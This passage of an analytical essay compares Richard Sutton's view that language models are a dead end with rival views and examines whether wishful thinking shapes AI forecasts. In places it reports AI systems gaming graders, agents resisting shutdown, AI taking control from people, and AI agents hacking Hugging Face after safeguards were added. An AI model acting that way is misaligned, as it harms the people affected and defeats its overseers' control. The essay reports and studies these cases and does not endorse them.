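Patel didn't mention that an economy built on oil has oil companies, which are in no hurry to change. Javed makes a similar complaint about the big AI laboratories. He told Sequoia Capital that any move to new learning algorithms will make performance worse before it gets better, and that the laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. This could explain why methods built on human knowledge last so long, but it doesn't show that a language model is a bad starting point.

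Sutton's own answer to Patel was more philosophical. He said that knowledge can give a learner a head start only if there is some truth to learn, and that language models have no definition of the right thing to say. This is fair for a model that has only imitated text. But once developers reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, there is a right answer, and it becomes possible to test whether what the model learned from text helps it find that answer. The Olympiad results suggest that it helps a great deal.

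By 2026 Sutton and Javed had conceded much of this. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was about models not learning after release, which is a much smaller objection than saying that language models start in the wrong place.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Karpathy accepts more of Sutton's criticism than Patel does. He agrees that humans shape language models throughout, by writing the text, picking the examples and tuning the RL tasks. He also agrees that animals don't learn by copying correct answers. A child can watch someone use a spoon, but nobody sends the right signals to its muscles. No one has an algorithm that could simply run in the world and become intelligent from experience alone.

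Karpathy doubts the two examples that people offer as proof that a machine could learn from experience alone. The first is AlphaZero, but he regards Go as a much harder version of noughts and crosses, closed and simple compared with the real world. The second is animals. Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. But a baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, and it couldn't have learned to do that by twitching its muscles at random. Its genes gave it a brain that was nearly ready. Nobody can re-run evolution on a computer, but there is plenty of text to train on, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". It prepares a network with billions of weights for RL.

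Karpathy says the companies are summoning ghosts instead of building animals. He told Patel, in remarks quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, that developers can and should make the ghosts a bit more like animals over time. He also thinks the ghosts might always stay different from animals, as aeroplanes did from birds, and still change the world. He says there is a double-digit percentage chance that his view is wrong, and he encourages the people who disagree with him.

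His answer to the problem of starting from nothing is the best one available. Sutton could also cite the zebra in support of his own view, because *Reward is enough* treats evolution as another process that maximizes reward, but evolution is far too slow to copy.

### Goals and predictions

Yicai reported that in Shanghai Sutton quoted the psychologist William James, who described the mind as reaching fixed ends by varied means. That gives a practical test for the claim that language models have no goal. A system has a goal if, when circumstances change, it changes its behaviour to reach the same end.

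The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes close to this test. Copies of the late snapshot that had learned different things about their grader behaved differently, and both mostly did what the grader would reward. James's definition doesn't require them to want approval for its own sake. Sutton was right that a model trained only to predict text has no goal of this kind, but wrong about the models that companies now sell, which have all had a great deal of RL. He partly conceded this to Patel when he said that a model working on mathematics is "in some way" given the goal of finding a proof. The idea that language models want nothing is therefore no longer a good reason for reassurance.

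But a chatbot's goal usually lasts for one task, while the agents Sutton has in mind would pursue theirs for life.

The claim about prediction has held up less well. Sutton said that language models can't predict what will happen, yet Jaffe and Sherburn found that recent ones can partly predict how experiments will turn out. Models that run code also change their approach when a program crashes. Sutton would reply that nothing has really surprised them, because the crash doesn't change their weights. If so, the claim about prediction is the same as the claim that they don't learn in use, and shouldn't count as a separate fault.

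He made a more specific claim to Sequoia Capital in 2026, that nobody in the field had learned a model of the world and then planned with it, though he half expected somebody to produce a counterexample. The obvious one is MuZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built after AlphaZero. MuZero learned for itself how games behave and used what it had learned to search ahead. The claim survives with Javed's qualification that no system plans with abstractions it discovered by itself. People constantly plan with such abstractions. Someone planning a trip from California to Edmonton thinks about flights and taxis, and doesn't predict every footstep.

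Sutton's proposed remedy is a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. The agent would pick out features of its situation, set itself the problem of bringing each one about, learn an option that does so, and learn what usually happens after it. It could then plan in large steps. ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, reports that in a talk on 19 July 2026 Sutton said a proper model of the world should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He also said that nobody can build OaK yet and that artificial general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

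### Learning in use

Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning once people start using them has held up best. Many people who work on language models share it. Patel had called it a huge problem in June 2025, and Sutskever agreed some months later, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

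Part of the difficulty is that a model learns little from each attempt. Patel points out that when developers train a model on results, it gets about one bit of information per episode, even if the episode runs to tens of thousands of words. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model already passes 99% of the time, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average. A person doing the same job would also learn from everything they saw along the way, such as how the client reacted and which files were out of date. The obvious fix is to train the model on everything it observes, but Patel's friends in research told him that the simplest way of doing this works badly.

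Continual learning works badly in neural networks because learning new things can overwrite what they already know, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he would address this by giving every weight its own step size, a number that controls how far the weight moves when the network learns from an example. The network would learn these step sizes from experience. Suppose a weight that matters for French grammar has a step size of 0.0001, and one that helps to store a new client's preferences has a step size of 0.1. The same training signal would move the second weight a thousand times as far, so the network would learn the preferences and keep its French.

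Continual backprop addresses a different problem, the loss of variety in a network's weights over long training. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, starts from random weights and relies on their variety to learn. Sutton's group therefore keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

Javed thinks these algorithms would work on language models too, but that developers couldn't add them to an existing one. They would have to train a new model so that it learned how to learn at the same time as it learned the content. This is expensive, but it doesn't make language models a dead end, because a company could follow Sutton's approach and still begin by training on text from the internet.

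The clearest progress so far has come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. When Huang and Lin brought up its models, Javed agreed that the weights of two of them, Tab and Composer, change in response to use, and he accepted both as examples of continual learning. Tab suggests the next edit, and Composer writes larger pieces of code. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or even millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. The large batch prevents forgetting. He finds this inefficient because anyone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. A nurse and a game designer might want opposite things from the same model, and the update will average their preferences.

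Sutton's statement that the weights never change is no longer true of every product, but no widely used model seems to learn separately from each person and keep what it learns. In early December, Douglas's forecast had less than a month left, and by Javed's standard it will probably turn out wrong.

Critics of Sutton can say that weights are the wrong place to look for learning. Karpathy counts what a model picks up within a conversation, or saves in its notes, as a kind of learning. Patel imagines a model that could choose to train itself on whatever no longer fits in its context window, and he wouldn't be surprised if something that simple were nearly enough. The right measure is whether the system gets better at a job by doing it, however it stores what it learned.

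An invented example shows why that ability matters. Suppose a model does 41% of a client's jobs well enough every month. A new employee manages 20% in the first month and improves by ten points a month, up to 90%. The employee overtakes the model in the fourth month and, with an average of 45% over six months, has done more good work in total by the end of the sixth. A company choosing between them needs to know how long the work will last as well as which one is better today.

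### Freelance jobs and simple pictures

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can do real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

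A technology at a dead end should have stopped improving, but the score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. This doesn't fully answer Sutton, because the models still fall short on most of the projects. More importantly, each freelance project has its own brief, so an agent can do well without remembering anything about the last client. The index therefore measures little of the ability Sutton thinks is missing, and a version in which each agent worked for the same client for a year would test it much better. The scores do show that companies can make a lot of progress without it.

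Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for weaknesses by collecting 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly changed versions of a question, they averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions about text.

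The pattern is roughly what Sutton would predict. He told Patel that language is a thin layer on top of what people share with other animals, and he likes Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Thinking longer doesn't help a model that has misread the picture. But the questions came from models' past mistakes, so they overstate how often models make mistakes, and the total number of errors is small. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get five in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The exam also tests only looking and answering, so it doesn't measure the skill a squirrel uses to get into a bird feeder that someone has just redesigned to keep it out.

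### Is mathematics a special case?

Language models trained with RL have achieved results in mathematics that few people expected. According to Patel, the best models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely do school competition problems in 2024, but they won gold at the Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

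Sutton's answer, which he gave Patel in September 2025, is that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. He made the same point to Sequoia Capital in 2026. In a game or a formal proof, the exact result of each move is known, so the program can plan without first learning a model.

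Sutton deserves credit for making an exception for mathematics a year before the Millennium result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say that nobody ever doubted AI could do whatever it has just done, and promise to reconsider after the next feat. Aaronson wasn't writing about Sutton, whose exception doesn't fit this description.

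Some of his other statements fit it better. In a 2026 speech, covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argued that the good parts of a model's output usually come from its source material, while the new parts go beyond it, which people call hallucination when the question is factual. A model that only imitates can't tell its good new ideas from its bad ones. The argument is sound for pure imitation, but RL with a proof checker supplies the judgement he says is missing. In Shanghai that July, according to Yicai, he said the current approach can't generate new knowledge. But a proof about fluid flow that mathematicians had sought for decades is new knowledge, so his statement holds only if the current approach excludes RL, which every leading company uses.

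The exception is also broader than it first seems. Patel argues that a lot of AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, because it is easy to measure and has plenty of known ideas that nobody has yet combined. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. Ord's point matters more for mathematics, where people want understanding, than for AI companies, which mostly want a recipe that works.

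This is why Patel changed his mind. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides mathematics, he cited METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Its staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speedup probably came from its use of AI.

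Patel still believes that current models lack something basic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he found it odd that companies were paying for RL exercises to teach models to use Excel or a web browser, and argued that this effort would be pointless if a system that learns like a human were close. In his reply to objections, he still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he no longer thinks people have to supply the missing ability themselves, because models that are good at narrow, measurable research might find it for them. This is one well-informed commentator's forecast, and it depends on continual learning being a problem that this kind of research can solve.

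### Who can claim the hybrids?

The systems behind these results were first trained on human text and then improved through RL, so both sides can cite them as evidence. Patel and Karpathy can say that imitation got the systems started. Sutton can say that the improvement came from trial and error, as he always said it would, and that his paper with Silver predicted the shift. When OpenAI's agents solve a famous problem, calling them language models doesn't settle who was right.

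Silver and Sutton's favourite example, AlphaProof, is a hybrid too. People supplied only about 0.1% of the proofs it learned from. The argument is about whether AlphaProof could have done without those human proofs or needed them to produce the rest, and counting proofs can't settle that.

Some results would be harder for both sides to claim:

| Test | Result that would favour Sutton | Result that would favour Patel and Karpathy |
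|---|---|---|
| Train one system with no human text and another with it, using the same computing power, on a wide range of real tasks | The system without text catches up and pulls ahead, as AlphaZero did | The system without text never gets far outside games and simulators |
| Give a model the same job for a year | It improves steadily only if its weights change | It improves about as much using notes and a long context window |
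| Give a model a video game unlike any it has seen | It needs far more practice than a person | It learns about as fast as a person |
| Train a model on text up to 1900, then let it reason and run experiments | It stays inside the physics of 1900 | It arrives at something like relativity |

The test without human text matters most, because it is the only one that separates the two ingredients. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build roughly the system the test requires. Neither it nor Oak Lab seems to have announced a system that can be compared with a leading language model, which isn't surprising, since both companies are less than a year old. A poor first result wouldn't prove much, given Javed's warning that things will get worse before they improve.

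Sutton and Silver could disagree about a model that mastered the year-long job by keeping good notes. It would meet the looser definition of learning in their joint paper but not the standard Sutton sets in interviews.

The game test may come first, if Erdil's forecast about Steam games is right. But a model could beat a game without learning it quickly. If it needs ten thousand attempts where a human player needs fifty, Sutton can fairly say the gap he described is still there.

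Even while arguing with Sutton, Patel expected that language models would reach artificial general intelligence first and that the systems they went on to build would almost certainly follow Sutton's ideas. That outcome would make it especially hard to judge the claim that language models are a dead end, because a language model would have designed the agents Sutton wants.

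## Whether attitudes to succession colour forecasts about language models

Sutton calls language models a dead end, and he also welcomes the idea that AI will take over from people. Someone who knows both opinions may suspect that his hopes for AI have shaped his forecast. To check this, it helps to separate three claims that people often run together:

- Language models won't become general agents, able to learn and pursue goals across the whole range of things people do.
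- Some other method will produce superintelligence.
- Superintelligence would be a good thing.

Sutton accepts all three claims, but a person could accept or reject any combination of them without contradiction. Someone who thinks machines will never match people can agree that language models won't become general agents and deny that anything else will. Someone who expects superintelligence from another method can be delighted or terrified by the prospect.

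### Russell, LeCun and Hinton

Stuart Russell shares Sutton's doubts about language models but not his optimism. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that language models may be a detour on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), that making them bigger isn't the answer, and that researchers still lack many basic concepts. He also said that the field has to plan for machines that exceed human abilities, and he disagreed with people who think the planet would be better off without humans.

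Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, thinks researchers already have the basic template for general intelligence, just as the Wright brothers had one for the aeroplane. Russell and Norvig disagree about language models, but both signed the extinction statement.

Yann LeCun shares Russell's doubts but hardly any of his fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. LeCun guesses 0%, Hinton about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, almost 100%.

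Hinton's work on neural networks helped make language models possible, and he takes the systems built on them very seriously. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the air. A moderately intelligent AI would get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that nobody meant that. But Hinton thinks an AI much cleverer than people might still take control from them because that is "the way to get stuff done". He told reporters that Congress may have only a year left to impose safety measures.

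Three famous people can't establish cause and effect, but their views show that a low opinion of language models is compatible with almost any level of fear about AI.

Sutton's doubts also shouldn't reassure anyone for long, because he expects superintelligence anyway. In 2025 he gave even odds of human-like AI by 2040. Assume that all of that chance comes from methods like his, and that someone else sees a separate 30% chance that language models will get there by then. The chance that at least one of the two succeeds is

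1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65

If Sutton then convinced this person that language models can't do it, the estimate would fall from 65% to 50%. The 50% is Sutton's own figure, but the 30% is invented.

Russell also gives a reason to expect that developers would keep pursuing AGI if language models failed. He puts the cash value of AGI at a minimum of about $15 quadrillion and compares it to a magnet that pulls harder as people get closer. Investors would have a strong motive to fund the next method. They might lose confidence for a while first, as they did before Sutton moved to Alberta in 2003, during what he calls an AI winter. So a dead end could delay AGI by some years, which would be useful if people used the time to work on safety.

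### How soon Sutton expects it

Sutton's dates vary a good deal:

- In March 2025 he put the chance of human-like AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.
- In June 2025, according to NUS News, he suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades, and that agents able to design and replicate things without prompting would take longer still.
- In July 2026 he said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.
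- Later in 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that a single design covering the whole range of intelligence was "within reach", and that he hoped to have much better continual learning in deep networks "in the next couple years".

Some of the spread arises because his forecasts are about different things. But his two forecasts from 2025 are consistent only if progress from human-like to superintelligent AI is slow. If "several decades" means at least thirty years, superintelligence arrives in 2055 or later, at least fifteen years after the date by which he gives human-like AI even odds. He hasn't explained why it would take so long. When Patel asked him to suppose that AGI already existed and consider how research would continue, he replied, "Then we're done."

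"Within reach" is vaguer. Huang had called the plan extremely ambitious, and Sutton answered that he and Javed had "a vision and inklings" of the steps. Their hardware target is easier to check. Javed said that running a trillion parameters on 20 watts is impossible with current technology but might be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton calculated that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, ten years allows 120/18, or about 6.7, doublings, making them about 100 times as efficient. The plan therefore needs an agent that could run on 2,000 watts today, roughly what an electric kettle uses. Javed thinks the right algorithm could manage with less. Oak Lab doesn't seem to have announced such an agent yet.

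These dates do not make Sutton a sceptic about AI in general. Definitions differ between forecasts, but his even odds by 2040 are sooner than the typical expert's. The latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken a year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of published forecasts, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s.

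### What wishes do to forecasts

Psychologists call expecting something because one wants it "desirability bias". *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) pooled experiments on games of chance in which researchers controlled what people wanted, usually by paying them if a marked card came up. When people had to predict yes or no, wanting the card multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 2.26. For example, if 40% of people predict a card that would cost them money, about 60% predict the same card when it pays. But when people gave a probability instead, wanting the card made practically no difference.

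If wishes affect flat predictions about AI more than probability estimates, as they did in the card experiments, Sutton's flat predictions ("dead end", "inevitable" and "unalloyed good") deserve more suspicion than his odds ("one in four by 2030"). However, the card players could usually see the odds, and nobody can see them for AI. In the few experiments that used more realistic questions, wishes did raise people's probability estimates slightly.

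Later experiments have strengthened the case that the bias is real. *Not by desire alone* cites studies that found the bias even when researchers assigned the desires at random, or offered participants as much as $50 for accurate predictions. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked American football fans for predictions every week of the 2008 season. Despite rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback, the fans were as overoptimistic about their own teams after four months as after four weeks.

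People's wishes affect their predictions more when the evidence is balanced. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues gave students a reason to support the blue or the yellow team, then asked them to predict the winners of toy car races. The students favoured their own team's car more when the two cars looked equally fast. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know someone will check their forecast, but nobody can check soon whether researchers will "eventually" work out intelligence, or whether succession will be good for the universe.

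A match between what people want and what they expect doesn't prove bias. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted a win for Hoover. Wishful thinking may explain some of these predictions, but some voters may have preferred the candidate they thought was winning, or known more about their own side. The same problem affects experts. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, experts' ratings of how desirable and how probable future scenarios were had a correlation of 0.43 (a perfect correlation would be 1). The experts may have been wishful, or they may have entered the field because they could see where work was going.

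### Looking for bias in Sutton's case

Wanting succession may be why Sutton expects it, but it doesn't explain his view of language models. Someone eager for AI to take over should welcome the fast progress of language models and be tempted to overrate them, whereas Sutton plays them down. He might want a particular kind of successor, a designed agent with goals of its own, and so be disappointed by a machine that imitates people. Even then, his wish would more directly affect his claims that succession is inevitable and that it will go well.

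One way to detect such a bias is to watch how a person's forecasts respond to news. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, did this with 900 Americans before the 2016 presidential election. They asked people who they wanted to win and who they thought would win, then showed them polls favouring a randomly chosen candidate. People revised their forecasts more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls agreed with what they had believed before. Testing Sutton this way would require dated odds from before and after good and bad news about AI, and he has published too few.

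Wishes can also affect how hard a person looks for problems. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports experiments in which people stopped gathering evidence sooner when it pointed to the answer they wanted, and gave welcome evidence more weight. A person who welcomes superintelligence might similarly stop too early when asking whether it is dangerous. If Sutton had this bias, we would expect him to examine arguments for danger less closely than he examines language models. His public remarks fit this pattern, since he makes a detailed technical case against language models but mostly answers worries about AI with general remarks about fear and control. But public talks are a poor measure of how much someone has thought about a subject, and he and Barto discussed the dangers at length in 2018. A point-by-point reply from him to Cohen's argument about the box and the camera would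 be good evidence against this bias.

Loyalty to his own method explains Sutton's doubts about language models better than a wish for AI to succeed humans does, and he partly admits to that loyalty. He told Patel that he had always been "hoping or rooting for" simple, general methods, and told Sequoia Capital that AlphaZero's success had made him feel vindicated. He is content to be out of step with his field for decades because he has occasionally turned out to be right. That attitude helps a scientist persist with an unpopular idea, whether the idea is good or bad.

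Uneven standards would be evidence of this loyalty, and the Patel interview contains a possible example. Patel argued that language models had learned to generalize, meaning to apply what they know to new problems, because they had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad questions. Sutton answered that finding the only solution to a problem doesn't count as generalizing. When a network does generalize well, he said, the researchers deserve the credit, because they tinkered until it worked. People tinkered with AlphaZero too, and a chess position may have only one winning move, yet he counts AlphaZero as a triumph for learning from experience. But he is at least partly even-handed, since he had already told Patel that no current method, including reinforcement learning, generalizes well enough.

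Money is the easiest of these motives to check because we know when Sutton's financial interests changed. He founded Oak Lab in July 2026, ten months after he told Patel that language models start in the wrong place. Oak Lab can't explain that opinion, though he was already working at Keen, which had also hired him for his ideas about reinforcement learning. If money drove his views, they should change when his stake does. After founding Oak Lab he spoke more kindly of language models, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple financial bias. But he also sounded more confident about his own approach, on a podcast whose hosts he had talked to about investing that same day. AI had also improved a great deal in the year since he spoke of "several decades", which could explain his shorter forecast without a financial motive.

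His technical view predates all of these temptations except loyalty. He was working on reinforcement learning by about 1980, and he told Sequoia Capital that *The Bitter Lesson* came from decades of watching the field, not from a reaction to the moment. When he went to Alberta in 2003 to keep working on learning, he had cancer and thought he had only months to live. Asked why he carried on, he quoted a saying credited to Benjamin Franklin, that people nearly always do things out of habit or vanity, and guessed that in his case it was habit.

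The remarks on succession that made Sutton notorious date from 2015 onwards, so they probably didn't produce his view of learning, which he formed decades before today's language models. His view of learning may instead have shaped his attitude to succession, since someone who thinks of intelligence as the pursuit of goals may find it easier to see a goal-seeking machine as an heir. Because he held the view so early, he didn't invent his objections to language models to suit his company. But he can't have formed it by studying those models, and he may have decided too early.

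### What a motive can and can't show

In *God and the Girl*, the philosopher Gaultier (2020) considers when an outsider should discount a belief that its holder wants to be true. Tom believes that Mary loves him, and he wants her to. His friend Peter believes that she doesn't, and doesn't want that to be true. Diane, who knows nothing else, has to bet on which of them is right. Gaultier argues that she should bet on Peter, because wishful thinking might explain Tom's belief but can't explain Peter's. He then applies the same reasoning to belief in God, without claiming that the belief is probably false because wishful thinking produced it.

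Gaultier's rule is for people in Diane's position, who have only opinions and wishes to go on. If she could read a letter from Mary, she would have little use for either friend's opinion. Sutton has given his reasons for thinking language models will fail, and anyone can compare those reasons with how the models have performed since. His motives matter more for claims he has mostly asserted, such as that succession will go well.

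The rule also gives Hinton's warnings some weight, though less than it seems. He presumably doesn't want his life's work to threaten humanity, but the warnings also imply that this work is enormously powerful, which most scientists would like to believe about their own.

### Experts who disagree about risk

Surveys can show whether the opinions that Sutton combines usually go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the survey, AGI meant AI better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. The average ratings differed sharply between groups:

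| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups that doubted current methods also thought people overstate the risk. This may simply be because people who think AGI is far away see less reason to worry now, and 42% of respondents agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. That explanation doesn't fit Sutton, who gives even odds of human-like AI within about fifteen years.

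Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see future AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to want AGI sooner, think the risks are overstated and believe people could switch it off. Others see it as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expect it to develop drives to preserve itself. Sutton fits neither cluster. Like the second group, he thinks advanced AI will be an agent with its own goals, but like the first, he wants people to build it and thinks the fear is overblown. Unlike someone who sees AI as a tool, he therefore needs an argument that agents with their own goals will be safe to live with.

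How soon respondents wanted AGI was one of the best predictors of how seriously they took the risk. Wanting AGI soon may lead people to play down the danger, but concluding that AI is dangerous would also lead people to want it later. Field surveyed each person only once, so it is unclear from the results whether the wish or the belief came first.

Field argues that many sceptics doubt the risks because they don't know the safety literature. Respondents were less likely to call the risks overstated if they were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Each respondent also read one of four short passages about AI, and none of the passages changed their minds much. Unfamiliarity can't explain Sutton's views,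 since he helped to write a textbook that discusses the dangers. The sample is also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method. It recruited 11 people worried about AI, all experts in relevant subjects, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant about 31. Rosenberg and colleagues published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

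The groups hardly converged. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. One of the best questions they found for narrowing it was whether, before 2030, testers would find that AI systems could act on their own in dangerous ways, such as avoiding being switched off. The researchers calculated that settling this question would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

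Wishes about the outcome can't explain much of this gap, because presumably nobody in either group wanted a catastrophe. The researchers traced it largely to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Much of the disagreement was also about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Sutton's disagreement with people who expect language models to reach AGI is also partly about when powerful agents will arrive, not whether they will.

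### People who fear AI and companies that sell it

People who fear AI may also be biased. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* questions whether people are generally too optimistic, and describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. Participants saw a grid representing the apples in an orchard, with the bad ones marked. They thought a farmer's daughter picking at random was more likely to pick a bad apple if the bad ones were fatally poisonous than if they were merely sour, though only the number of bad apples should matter. Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, so people who think about it a lot may overestimate its chance. A researcher could test this by giving people equally strong evidence for a mild harm and for a catastrophe, then comparing their estimates of how likely each is.

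Safety researchers also have a professional interest in AGI arriving by current methods, because it makes their work urgent. They were much more likely than Field's other respondents to say that current methods can produce it. Lowering their risk estimates when the news improves would be a sign of good faith, but a weak one, because people accept good news easily and less danger is good news even for those who study it. Six of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise lowered theirs, and three of those six said that policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since OpenAI released GPT-4. It would be stronger evidence if safety researchers publicly concluded that their own line of research wasn't needed.

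Companies that sell language models have the most money at stake. They gain if investors believe that language models lead to AGI, and if customers believe that the products are safe. Their unhedged predictions therefore deserve the same suspicion as Sutton's. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic will probably turn out wrong about continual learning in 2026, but one wrong forecast doesn't prove bias. It would be good evidence of bias if company researchers' forecasts about their own methods were repeatedly too hopeful and outsiders' forecasts weren't.

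Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. In September 2026, after hundreds of AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. Ma also reports that OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. Neither statement helps to sell chatbots, though both could still serve a company's interests. A company might admit to a hack because someone else was about to reveal it, and rivals that all slow down together lose less than one that slows down alone.

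Hinton thinks the companies' support for slowing down is better than nothing but not enough. He wants the government to have independent evaluators test AI models, and says lawmakers responded well to a comparison with how the US Food and Drug Administration ensures that drugs are safe. Drug trials limit wishful thinking by having researchers say in advance what result would count as failure. Neither Sutton nor the companies that sell language models have done that for their main forecasts.
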